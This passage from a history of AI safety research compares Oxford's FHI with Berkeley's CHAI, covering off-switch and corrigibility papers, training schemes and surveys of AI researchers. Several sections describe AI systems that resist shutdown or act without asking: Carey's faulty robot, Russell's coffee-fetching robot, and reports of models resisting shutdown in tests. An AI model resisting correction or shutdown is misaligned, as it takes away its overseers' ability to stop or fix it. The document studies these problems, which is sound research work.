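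Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that their model makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information about the goal. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to deal more generally with humans who may not be rational.

### When the machine's model is wrong

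Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that the robot's uncertainty about what a person wants does not address mistakes about how those wants translate into value. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to everyone, while a risky action is worth 2 to half of all users and −50 to the other half. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, so that the robot values the risky action at 54 for the users it would harm.

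A faulty robot always takes the risky action, whatever the user says. In one game in twenty, the robot is faulty and has the wrong sort of user, which lowers the user's average payoff by 2.5 per game. No action is worth more than 2, so the user expects to lose overall. Letting the user order a shutdown does not help, because the faulty robot would calculate that obeying is a mistake.

Carey compared this with a robot that obeys the shutdown order because a separate piece of code forces it to. The user could then ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot did something else, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But the losses return if the robot finds a way to avoid situations in which the user can give the order. Carey wanted a shutdown module small and simple enough for programmers to check rigorously, and a machine with no motive to remove it and a slight motive to keep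 it. He did not reject the whole framework, since he thought researchers could probably describe such a machine as an assistance game.

Soares and colleagues had warned of something similar in *Corrigibility*, nearly two years before the off-switch paper. They imagined a machine that is unsure how to make people satisfied and so tries to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist people who tried to stop it from drugging them, because its uncertainty covers only the possibilities its programmers thought to include.

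CHAI accepted the point. Russell (2020), in *2020 Progress Report*, writes that the off-switch paper "does not fully resolve the issue of incorrigibility", because a machine with the wrong starting beliefs might become wrongly convinced that it knew people's preferences perfectly, and then resist shutdown. Russell still thought that the paper had made the problem smaller and easier to discuss, since critics could say exactly which assumption they rejected, as Carey had done. Elsewhere in the report, Russell says of machines built on CHAI's principles that "they allow themselves to be switched off", without repeating the qualification.

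CHAI's own researchers found further conditions. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed that the result depends on the robot losing nothing by asking for human feedback. In the 60% example, if consulting a perfect judge reduced the payoff by more than 4, the robot would act without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, considered an AI that knows things the human does not.

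In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer has an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old system or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. Running new code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. If the AI always asks first, the user's best policy is to say yes only on the new system, which is worth 1 on average. The two do better if the AI runs old code without asking and checks only before running new code, which is worth 1.75 on average. The AI therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and they share the same goal. Giving the user more information does not always help and can lead the AI to defer less.

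### Shutdown research since 2025

Later work has continued to test the condition about uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who sends the robot imperfect signals about their own preferences. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If the human's reasoning is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then uncertainty may not be enough.

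*AssistanceZero* tested methods for solving large assistance games in a building environment similar to the video game Minecraft, with about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Researchers can therefore apply the framework to problems far larger than the one about staples and paperclips, though even a larger list of possible goals may not include the right one.

Other researchers doubt that uncertainty should be relied on so heavily. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that a machine's deference depends on how well it judges its own uncertainty and where else it can get information. It conjectures that machines normally treat their goals as settled. It also mentions Paul Christiano's rival view that rewarding deference in training might produce self-sustaining corrigibility.

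The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a solution that does not rely on the machine being uncertain. His machine would have no preference between a short run and a long one, but would prefer better results among runs of the same length. Since pressing the off switch only changes the length of the run, the machine would have no reason to prevent it.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) describes two more proposals. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues would rank avoiding shutdown as infinitely worse than failing at a task, so that no amount of success could make up for it. This works only if everything around the machine can tolerate its stopping. Vincent Conitzer suggests building a machine whose main goal is to be switched off. It would have no motive to resist, but any version of this idea has to deal with the danger, described in *Corrigibility*, that the machine will misbehave to get people to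 switch it off.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions how much of this work is necessary. He distinguishes resisting shutdown in general from resisting it when the machine's actions would cause an existential catastrophe. A machine may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and a catastrophe would frustrate most of them. So the usual argument from self-preservation does not show that it would resist in the cases that matter most. He accepts that some recent models have resisted shutdown in tests, but those tests involved no serious harm, and clearer instructions removed much of the resistance. He also argues that the proposed solutions impose a high "safety tax" by making machines worse at their work, which fits the trade-off the Berkeley researchers found in 2016.

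Carey's example suggests a reply to Thorstad's objection. The faulty robot is convinced that its most harmful action is its best one, so its dislike of catastrophe would not make it obey. The objection is strongest for a machine that can recognise a catastrophe it is about to cause.

### Who wrote the papers and where they appeared

| Work | Authors' institutions | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
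| Utility indifference (Armstrong) | FHI | FHI technical report, 2010 |
| Corrigibility (Soares and colleagues) | MIRI and FHI | AAAI workshop on AI and ethics, 2015 |
| Safe interruptibility (Orseau and Armstrong) | Google DeepMind, FHI and MIRI | Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), 2016 |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Berkeley computer science | NeurIPS, 2016 |
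| The off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Berkeley computer science, with one author also at OpenAI | IJCAI, 2017 |

Armstrong and his MIRI colleagues turned a general worry into a design problem with conditions that a solution had to meet. They mostly took the machine's goal as given and tried to attach a shutdown command to it, and their clearest results explain why particular attempts fail. The Berkeley group changed the goal itself. Their machine served a person whose wishes it had to discover, so that person pressing the off switch gave it useful evidence. This was a natural step for the group because they already worked on inferring goals from behaviour. They also knew the earlier work. The off-switch paper describes its model as similar in spirit to the shutdown problem in *Corrigibility*, and the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

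Armstrong's 2010 report came from a philosophy faculty, but it consists largely of definitions and proofs. The two sides differ more clearly in where they published than in whether they used mathematics. Both Berkeley papers appeared at selective conferences, while the first two papers from Armstrong's side appeared as an in-house report and at a workshop. A workshop was a reasonable place for *Corrigibility*, which ended without a solution.

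But *Safely Interruptible Agents* is an exception to this pattern. Armstrong was working in a philosophy faculty when he presented at UAI, which Russell's 2020 report lists among the most selective conferences. The paper dealt with learning methods that the conference's audience already used, and its other author worked at a leading AI company. With the right subject and co-author, an Oxford fellow could evidently reach machine learning researchers.

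It is also hard to credit either university centre with all of its side's work. Three of the four people who wrote *Corrigibility* worked for MIRI, which is in the city of Berkeley but is not part of the university. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) lists Armstrong as a MIRI research associate. The Berkeley team published its first paper in June 2016, two months before CHAI opened, so the work began in the computer science department. A doctoral student there wrote both of the team's papers with three professors from the same department. Armstrong was the only FHI author on any of the three papers from his side, and for two of them he found his co-authors outside Oxford.

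## 2016–2021: What each centre published and whom it trained

By October 2016 all four centres were active, and FHI and CHAI both grew quickly over the next few years. Paper totals depend on who decides which papers to count, so they are an imperfect way to compare the centres, though a convenient one.

CHAI's researchers published 54 papers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, according to Russell's 2022 report. A total like that covers more than safety research, because CHAI's lists seem to include whatever its faculty write. The first paper in the bibliography of *Progress Report* (Russell 2020) is about how a network of computers can choose a leader. Joseph Halpern of Cornell, one of CHAI's investigators, wrote it with two colleagues, and would probably have done so even if CHAI had never existed.

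A stricter bibliography could include only papers directly motivated by concern about advanced AI. That would exclude Halpern's paper, but motives are hard to judge from outside, and the rule favours organisations already known for safety. Around 2018, for example, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford found ways to prove that small changes to an image could not alter a trained network's answer. The same proofs would have qualified easily if MIRI had published them with an introduction about superintelligence. In the rule's defence, thousands of papers on reliable software have some bearing on AI safety, and few people could read them all, let alone say which ones matter.

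This bias mostly hurts researchers outside the four centres. Comparing the centres with each other is difficult for a different reason. FHI's technical staff worked on little besides safety, while CHAI's professors had many other interests. The kinds of papers each centre wrote and where it submitted them are more informative than the number of papers.

### Berkeley writes for its own field

Russell wrote in his 2020 report that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored", and CHAI accordingly aimed most of its papers at selective mainstream conferences. The report lists NeurIPS, ICML, IJCAI, UAI, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the main conference on human-robot interaction.

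CHAI seems to have kept to this policy. The report describes the centre's main outputs since 2016, leaving out the groups at Michigan and Cornell. It lists three books and 20 papers and reports, and 14 of those 20 appeared at one of the six conferences. CHAI chose which work to highlight, so the proportion across everything it wrote may be lower.

Besides the papers on assistance games, the list includes several that narrow a broad worry to a problem researchers can test or prove something about. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student who had switched to AI safety from programming languages, worked with Dragan, Abbeel and others on what a robot can learn about people before it has seen them do anything. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been careful to walk round it. A robot that reasons this way has reason to leave the vase alone, even if its instructions don't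 mention vases.

Adam Gleave and colleagues took programs that had learned to play simulated physical games, such as getting past an opponent, and trained new opponents to beat them. Some of these opponents won by falling over and moving their limbs oddly, which disrupted the other program's play, rather than by playing well. Researchers later used the same idea in the attack on Go programs.

Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Russell asked how one machine should serve several people who disagree, a question closer to moral philosophy. Suppose two people share a robot, and one thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow while the other thinks there is a 10% chance. Rather than each having the robot for half the day, both would prefer a deal in which it works for the first person if it rains and for the second if it doesn't, because each then expects a 90% chance of having it all day. A robot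 that serves both owners as well as possible, judged by each owner's own beliefs, will therefore come to favour whoever made the better predictions. Their paper, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2018, extends the economist John Harsanyi's theorem on combining people's preferences to cover people with different beliefs.

CHAI's broadest treatment of catastrophe was a long report, not a conference paper, that Critch and David Krueger wrote in 2020. They examined how AI could threaten human existence, including AI that falls short of superintelligence, and how 29 areas of research bear on that danger. They drew attention to the risk from many AI systems interacting in ways nobody had analysed. The report resembles FHI's publications more than CHAI's others.

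Russell could also reach computer scientists in a way no philosopher could match, through the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. Almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it. The fourth edition, published in 2020, explains the risks of giving a machine a fixed objective and covers most of the technical material in CHAI's main papers. Students who had never heard of CHAI could therefore learn its ideas in an ordinary course, if their lecturers taught those pages.

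### Oxford's technical turn

FHI's researchers also began to publish at AI conferences, partly to answer sceptical practitioners, as Sandberg recalls. A working experiment might persuade them where a philosophical argument probably would not.

Much of this work involved Owain Evans, who had won one of the Future of Life Institute's first grants. In *Trial without Error* (2017), William Saunders, Evans and two colleagues addressed the practical problem that somebody has to watch a machine in order to interrupt it. A program that learns by trial and error may need millions of attempts, too many for a person to supervise. They had a person watch a program learning to play Atari video games and block any move that would lead to what they had defined as a catastrophe. After about four hours, a second program learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over.

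The method prevented every catastrophe that was simple to recognise. It prevented many of the more complicated ones but not all, partly because the learning program found situations in which its supervisor made mistakes. The researchers also estimated that the method would need an impractical amount of human labour in harder environments. Armstrong and Orseau's earlier theoretical work had proved that a robot could learn properly despite interruptions, and this experiment showed how hard it might be to interrupt one at the right moments.

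Four years later Evans turned to language models. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief or misconception, in 38 categories including health, law, finance and politics. People answered 94% of the questions truthfully. The best of the models tested, which included GPT-3 and GPT-2, answered 58% truthfully.

The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models do better on most language tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because engineers train language models to predict text that people have written, much of it from the web. If many web pages repeat the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, a model that gets better at predicting the web will also get better at repeating the myth. Making a model larger therefore improves its predictions but may make it worse at what its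 engineers want it to do. For this reason, Lin and colleagues thought that further training with a different objective was more promising than size alone.

The questions were deliberately difficult, so the 58% figure is a poor guide to how often those models were wrong in ordinary use, and models have changed a great deal since 2021. Even so, the result was a measurable case of the problem Russell and Bostrom had both described, in which a system serves people less well as it gets better at pursuing its stated objective. Other researchers could run the same questions on their own models, which is how benchmarks spread through machine learning.

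FHI did not produce much work of this kind. In the part of his history on AI risk and safety, Sandberg cites 11 works other than books and surveys of experts: four journal articles, two FHI technical reports, two preprints, an online textbook, a workshop paper and one selective-conference paper, by Orseau and Armstrong. His list is incomplete, since it omits *TruthfulQA*, but one out of 11 is far below CHAI's 14 out of 20.

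FHI also relied on partners elsewhere for technical work. Jacob Hilton, who worked on *TruthfulQA*, was at OpenAI, and Orseau was at DeepMind. An FHI fellow could gain access to a company's models, computers and engineers by finding the right collaborator, while Berkeley's professors had doctoral students close at hand.

### Races, forecasts and governance

Oxford produced far more work than Berkeley on what governments and companies should do about advanced AI. Some of this work was mathematical. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, where each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

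As a simpler example, suppose two companies are racing, and winning is worth 100 while losing is worth nothing. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50. A company that skips its safety tests while its rival stays careful raises its chance of winning to 75%, but a fifth of its wins end in disaster and are worth nothing. It expects 0.75 × 0.8 × 100 = 60, so it skips the tests. Its rival now expects 25 by staying careful and 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40 by skipping them, so it skips them too. Each company then expects 40 instead of 50, and there is a 20% chance of disaster.

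The outcome depends on how much each company minds losing. If each values a safe win by its rival at 50, two careful companies each expect 75. A company that skipped its tests would expect only 72.5, so neither has a reason to be the first to cut corners. In the full model, hostility between teams also increases the danger, and a larger number of teams can too. More surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know how close the race is, because they then have more reason to take risks. All of this assumes that the first powerful AI will decide everything, a forecast that Bostrom's argument about superintelligence also depends on.

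Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up its AI governance programme and published a research agenda for the subject in 2018. According to Sandberg, FHI had come to think that even a complete technical solution might not be enough, because somebody would still have to make sure developers used it.

The programme's subjects were varied. Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on China's AI capabilities corrected several common beliefs about the country's competition with the United States. Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share any enormous future profits widely. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, for lessons about controlling AI.

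FHI also helped make surveys of AI experts a regular practice. Katja Grace led the best known of them in 2017, with Dafoe and Evans among her co-authors. The respondents expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave some probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Sandberg finds little consensus in such surveys and doubts that experts are good at this sort of forecast, but he thinks it is worth knowing what people in the field believe.

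In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questioned FHI's own assumptions. He argued that companies would have little need for a single machine with goals of its own, because they could get most of the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating a document or designing a part. If he was right, some of the risks Bostrom had described would be easier to avoid.

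Philosophy deserves little direct credit for the work on governance. Dafoe is a political scientist, and Cambridge's centres wrote about policy without being hosted by a philosophy faculty. FHI's general aims and its funding probably mattered more. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and much more in 2018, without tying either grant to a narrow topic, so FHI could expand in whatever direction it thought most useful.

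The host's discipline may have had more influence at Berkeley, by discouraging such work. A doctoral student in computer science who spent three years on the Baruch Plan would have struggled to get a job in the field. Russell did advise governments and international organisations, and CHAI commented on draft rules for AI in the European Union and the United States. But policy was mostly a sideline for people whose careers depended on technical papers, whereas Dafoe's researchers could work on it full-time.

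### Fellows and doctoral students

FHI peaked just before the pandemic at around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Desks filled every available space, and people had to stand at research meetings. FHI extended only a minority of contracts, so many of these people did not stay long.

FHI set up two training schemes in 2018. Owen Cotton-Barratt led the Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute. FHI started it because so many applicants for its ordinary posts seemed too attached to narrow topics and uninterested in connecting their research to anyone else's. The other scheme funded doctoral students in other Oxford departments. A student in zoology or law could spend time among people who worried about human extinction, but still had to satisfy a supervisor and examiners in their own field.

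CHAI's count of nine faculty investigators and about 25 doctoral students dates from 2020, when the centre also had 18 affiliated faculty and five staff. Russell's 2022 report repeats these numbers word for word, but adds that eight graduate students had since joined and others had finished. The numbers overstate how many people worked mainly on safety, for the same reason that CHAI's publication lists do.

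Several of CHAI's investigators sat on the committee that chose doctoral students for Berkeley's AI laboratory. The committee noticed that more applicants were mentioning CHAI in their statements, and in autumn 2020 a record six new doctoral students came to work with Russell and Dragan. CHAI's students shared a building with the rest of the laboratory and saw its other researchers every day. They could also take graduate courses on the subject:

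| Term | Course | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2016 | Human-Compatible AI | Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan |
| Autumn 2018 | Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence | Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell |
| Spring 2020 | Foundations for Beneficial AI | Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday (philosophy), Shachar Kariv (economics) and Stuart Russell |

The 2020 course dealt mainly with how to make decisions on behalf of many people, which philosophers and economists have studied for far longer than computer scientists. CHAI thus brought philosophy into its teaching when its researchers encountered a philosophical problem in their own work. Most of the students still received their degrees from technical departments, although one, Tom Gilbert, took a doctorate in machine ethics and epistemology.

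CHAI also trained people outside Berkeley, and it served the smaller safety community as well as trying to reach the mainstream. Its annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it was held online. Just over half of the 2020 participants said they had made significant changes to their work as a result, though previous participants had recommended the guests, who were likely to be sympathetic already. By then, Shah's weekly *Alignment Newsletter* had more than 1,700 subscribers and had summarised almost 1,500 technical papers.

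### How one professor produces another

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on the off-switch game as a doctoral student, became an assistant professor at MIT in July 2021. Departments want new professors who can publish at their discipline's best conferences, teach its courses and win its grants. Hadfield-Menell had papers at NeurIPS and IJCAI, which a computer science hiring committee could assess at once. Such a committee would also take seriously the opinions of his supervisors, Russell, Dragan and Abbeel. He had organised workshops at NeurIPS and ICML, where people in the field could meet him.

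Candidates for these posts give the department a talk on their research. As far as Russell knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired after a talk focused on the risks of misaligned AI and CHAI's approach to them. An assistant professor can admit doctoral students straight away, and some of those students will become professors themselves. A centre that trains even a few future professors can therefore spread its subject to other universities without paying for it.

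FHI had no comparable route. A research scholar left after two years with experience and contacts, but no doctorate from the programme and perhaps no publications that a particular department would value. Many former members did well elsewhere. Sandberg mentions a network of new non-profits, which could not award doctorates, and several junior researchers spent time in government advising on technology. Both suited people who wanted to influence policy.

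Most of CHAI's students did not become professors either. Russell reported in 2022 that six had completed doctorates in the previous 18 months and taken jobs at DeepMind, MIT, Cornell Tech, Stanford, Oregon State University and the self-driving car company Cruise. Shah went to DeepMind, and the jobs at Cornell Tech and Stanford were temporary research positions. Karthika Mohan, who became an assistant professor at Oregon State, had been a postdoc at CHAI rather than a student.

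Two other CHAI alumni had become professors by then, Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford and Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton. Sadigh came from another Berkeley laboratory and got to know CHAI by working with Dragan. Like Hadfield-Menell, both were at Berkeley before CHAI opened, so CHAI does not deserve all the credit for their careers. Fisac became interested in the subject when he took Russell and Dragan's course on it in spring 2016. As professors in a computer science department, Russell and Dragan could teach the course months before they had a centre or the grant to pay for one.

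## 2014–2026: How machine learning researchers received the arguments

CHAI sent its papers to mainstream conferences because its researchers expected computer scientists to listen to work that looked like their own. Surveys of AI researchers offer one way to test that expectation, and the earliest is older than any of the four centres. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Müller and Bostrom report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that about half of those who answered a question about intelligent machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

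### Bostrom's experts and Etzioni's

Müller and Bostrom ran a poll from Oxford in 2012 and 2013, partly to supply figures for *Superintelligence*. They asked respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and to divide 100% probability among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to an existential catastrophe. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the two bad outcomes.

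| Group | Replies | Bad or extremely bad | Extremely bad only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 35% | 18% |
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 36% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 19% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 21% | 8% |
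| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 31% | 18% |

Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey put the overall chance of a bad outcome at about one in three, but two-thirds of them had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The remaining respondents, from two other groups, put the chance nearer one in five.

The details Müller and Bostrom report don't support a divide between disciplines, although they call the two more worried groups "theoretical" and the other two "technical". They say that the vast majority of people at the general-intelligence conferences did technical work, so the most worried group consisted largely of technical people who thought general AI was worth trying to build. Of the 170 respondents, 107 gave computer science as their home discipline and only 20 gave philosophy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave one of the firmest refusals to take part,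 calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who also ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, doubted that Bostrom's respondents represented the field. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up the institute in 2014 partly to counter the message that AI could menace humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. In March 2016 AAAI, the main American AI association, sent Etzioni's one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, whom it recognizes for long records of achievement in AI. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, named his book, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied (41%). None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

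Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to the article's subtitle, few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity. He also quoted comments from some of the fellows, including an anonymous one who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reprinted that passage.

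Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. Bostrom's book does not depend on superintelligence being close, and Bostrom thought the experts he had polled put too little probability on late dates.

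The two polls agree fairly well about timing. The typical respondent in Müller and Bostrom's group of most-cited researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, and even odds that superintelligence would follow within another 30 years. Anyone with those views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in the 2016 poll.

Dafoe and Russell's evidence about danger was thin. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. Only 29 of these researchers had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people, and a bad outcome need not be a catastrophe. Etzioni had more replies from eminent researchers, but he had asked them about dates. Neither poll could show how dangerous the field as a whole thought AI was.

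In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and said that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still disagreed with Dafoe and Russell about many details of the arguments.

### Asking the field about Russell's argument

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began a series of much larger surveys. FHI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy supported the first. It went to everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, so it did not rely, as Müller and Bostrom's survey had, on people who had chosen to attend a conference on general AI.

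One set of questions in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) began with a summary of the case for concern, credited to Stuart Russell. The summary combines the difficulty of specifying human values with the idea of instrumental convergence, then explains why small omissions can matter. If an objective depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the rest to extremes. Suppose a hospital tells a program to cut waiting times without mentioning the nurses' sleep. The program may schedule 30-hour shifts because nothing in its objective counts against them.

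The blog Slate Star Codex described this as basically Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument, framed to sound normal and unthreatening. The survey therefore tested how computer scientists responded to an argument close to the Oxford one, presented in a colleague's words and under his name.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| The argument points to a very important problem, or one of the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
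| One of the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The 2016 figures for Russell's argument come from Slate Star Codex's account of the results. The others come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

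Even in 2016, only 11% of respondents said the argument pointed to no real problem. Respondents disagreed more about whether to do anything about it yet. The share who thought the problem less valuable to work on than other problems in AI fell from 63% in 2016 to 40% in 2022.

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for machines that outperform people at everything moved by one year, but the share of researchers who called Russell's problem very important rose by 19 points. Between the second and third surveys, ChatGPT came out, the forecast moved 13 years closer, and support for the argument fell slightly. If researchers had accepted the argument mainly because they came to expect powerful AI sooner, the larger rise should have come after 2022.

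Other explanations are possible. AI improved visibly between 2016 and 2022, and researchers who watched a program exploit a badly written objective might have come to agree with Russell without changing their forecasts. Conferences also grew, so the later surveys reached many people who had not been in the field in 2016. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, though Grace and colleagues saw no notable effect from this.

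Researchers accepted some parts of the argument more readily than others. In a 2023 survey, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some advanced AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. They were more doubtful that such systems would take actions to gain power, the only one of 11 traits to which the typical respondent gave less than an even chance. Bostrom's argument that a badly chosen goal could lead to catastrophe depends on something like this trait. In the same survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many researchers apparently thought that Russell's summary described a real technical problem but that much of the wider alarm was confused.

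Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, tried to check whether the people who replied to their 2016 survey were typical. Their invitation had not mentioned the subject, and respondents differed only slightly from non-respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country. This makes some kinds of bias less likely, but it can't show whether the two groups held the same opinions. Results also vary with wording. Grace's surveys found a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, while a separate 2019 survey of 296 conference authors, *Forecasting AI Progress*, found 2% on a similar question, according to AI Impacts.

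Every respondent to the question about Russell's argument saw his name. The answers therefore cannot show how many people agreed because of his name, which limits their use for comparing the disciplines.

### The term and the idea

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed AI experts on how much they knew about existential risk from AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied (about 10%). Two-thirds were academics.

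More than a decade after Bostrom's paper on machine motives, one of his two main terms, "instrumental convergence", was still unfamiliar to most of the people it was supposed to concern. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% (70% among academics) had never heard of it or knew only the name. "The AI alignment problem" was more familiar, and 47% knew it well or fairly well.

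Machine learning researchers are often unfamiliar with specialist terms from their own field too. Of the same respondents, 43% knew little or nothing about empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of how machines learn from examples. Respondents could also accept an idea about AI risk without knowing the term for it. Just over half agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. However, 35% agreed that people could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, so the papers from Oxford and Berkeley on the off-switch problem had evidently not convinced everyone.

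Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who finds an argument implausible has little reason to learn its vocabulary. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the survey. They knew the terms and were worried about the risks, so their answers alone would have produced some of the correlation.

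Field also gave each respondent one of four texts at random. One came from Russell's 2014 essay, which also supplied the summary in Grace's surveys. The others were a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people completed enough of the survey to be included in the results, about 22 for each text, so the test could have missed a modest effect. None of the texts was by a philosopher, so the test provides little evidence about whether an author's discipline affects how readers respond.

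### Whether the messenger mattered

Sceptics of AI risk questioned the credentials of the people warning about it. In 2015, when Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were in the news for their concerns, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* objected that none of them was an AI researcher. It quoted Etzioni, who thought the popular fear confused intelligence with autonomy, the capacity to act independently. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* complained that critics kept raising the standard. They had first dismissed the subject because only "random Internet crackpots" believed in it, and when Oxford philosophers and MIT cosmologists joined in, they replied that no real experts did.

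Judea Pearl, who won computing's Turing Award in 2011, endorsed Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, saying it had converted him to Russell's concerns. He called Russell a leading authority on AI, unlike "outside alarmists and futurists". Publishers print endorsements to sell books, and Pearl did not name Nick Bostrom. Still, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been out for five years, and Pearl gave Russell's position in the field as a reason to listen to him.

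Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) likewise valued *Human Compatible* partly as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. The reviewer already agreed with Russell, so the review is better evidence of supporters' hopes for the book than of its effect on sceptics.

Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with around 100 AI researchers are the closest available evidence to testimony from ordinary members of the field. According to Field, Gates reported that machine learning researchers preferred material written for them, which tended to be more technical, less philosophical and written by other machine learning researchers. This supports CHAI's approach, but the researchers might have responded just as well to a philosopher who wrote in the same technical style, since either the writer's profession or the style could explain the preference.

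### Computer scientists who were not persuaded

In 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He and Russell had worked out the mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning, the technical idea behind Berkeley's programme, so unfamiliarity with that idea cannot explain his view.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, debated Russell on Facebook in 2019. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had just published an article arguing that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Russell answered with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Although this robot has no wish for power and no instinct to survive, it would disable a person who might switch it off, for the same reason that Armstrong's uncorrected machine disables its off button.

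LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that engineers would correct problems as they appeared. He did not find a mistake in the reasoning. The dispute was over whether designers could think of every safeguard they needed and whether an early failure would leave them time to correct it, which a theorem cannot settle. Russell and LeCun still disagreed even though they belonged to the same discipline, both had high standing, and the argument was highly formal.

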